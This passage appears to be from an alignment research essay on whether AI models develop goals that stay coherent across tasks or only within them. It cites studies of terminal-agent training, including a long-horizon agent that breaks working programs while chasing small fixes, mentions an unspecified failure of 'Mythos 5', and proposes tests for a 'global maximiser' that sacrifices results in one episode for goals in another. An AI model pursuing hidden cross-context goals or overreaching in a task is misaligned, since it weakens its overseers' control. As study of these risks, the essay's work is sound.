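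Training seems to make models more persistent within a task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes training on long records of computer work in which exploring, changing strategy and checking all serve one goal. The trained models improved on all 12 benchmarks.

But persistence can go too far. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that a model trained with a longer horizon was the best at recovering from setbacks but did worse on some easy tasks. It would write a program that worked, notice a small formatting problem, and break the program while trying to fix it. On one task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and averaged 23.1 rounds, while a model trained with half the horizon succeeded in five of eight and averaged 13. Eight attempts are too few to prove much, but this failure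 to stop is a milder version of what went wrong with Mythos 5.

An agent can be consistent within each task without having one ranking of outcomes across all contexts. A locksmith might spend one week opening a client's safe and the next making another client's safe impossible to open. She is consistent within each job but has no overall preference about whether safes open. Training on many separate tasks rewards a model for behaving like the locksmith, since it has to drop each goal when the next task begins. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee coherence. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

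The two kinds of coherence could still converge. If a model ran a company for several years, that one task would cover nearly everything it did, and consistency within the task would amount to a lasting goal. Memory may matter more than the length of tasks. *The Horizon Gap* points out that even a system that can take in a very long text at once has no real long-term memory if it keeps nothing from one session to the next. If a model had a memory shared across conversations, it could notice that its work in one was undoing its work in another, and the pressure that Grace describes could then take effect.

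Developers also train models directly for consistency across contexts. Jhaveri and colleagues cite methods that teach models to respond the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, and others that stabilise a model's character. They expect models' goals to become more coherent as a result, though they accept that characters still drift in long sessions. But a model can have a stable character without having a stable ranking of outcomes. With better training, the assistant that helps both tenant and landlord would only help both more reliably.

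Researchers can test whether a model is consistent only within tasks or is a global maximiser, pursuing a single goal across all of them. A model that is consistent only within tasks should never give up anything in one episode to bring about a result in another. If a model made such sacrifices without being told to, and for the same end in many unrelated contexts, that would be much better evidence for a global maximiser than any number of answers to preference questions about items such as kayaks.
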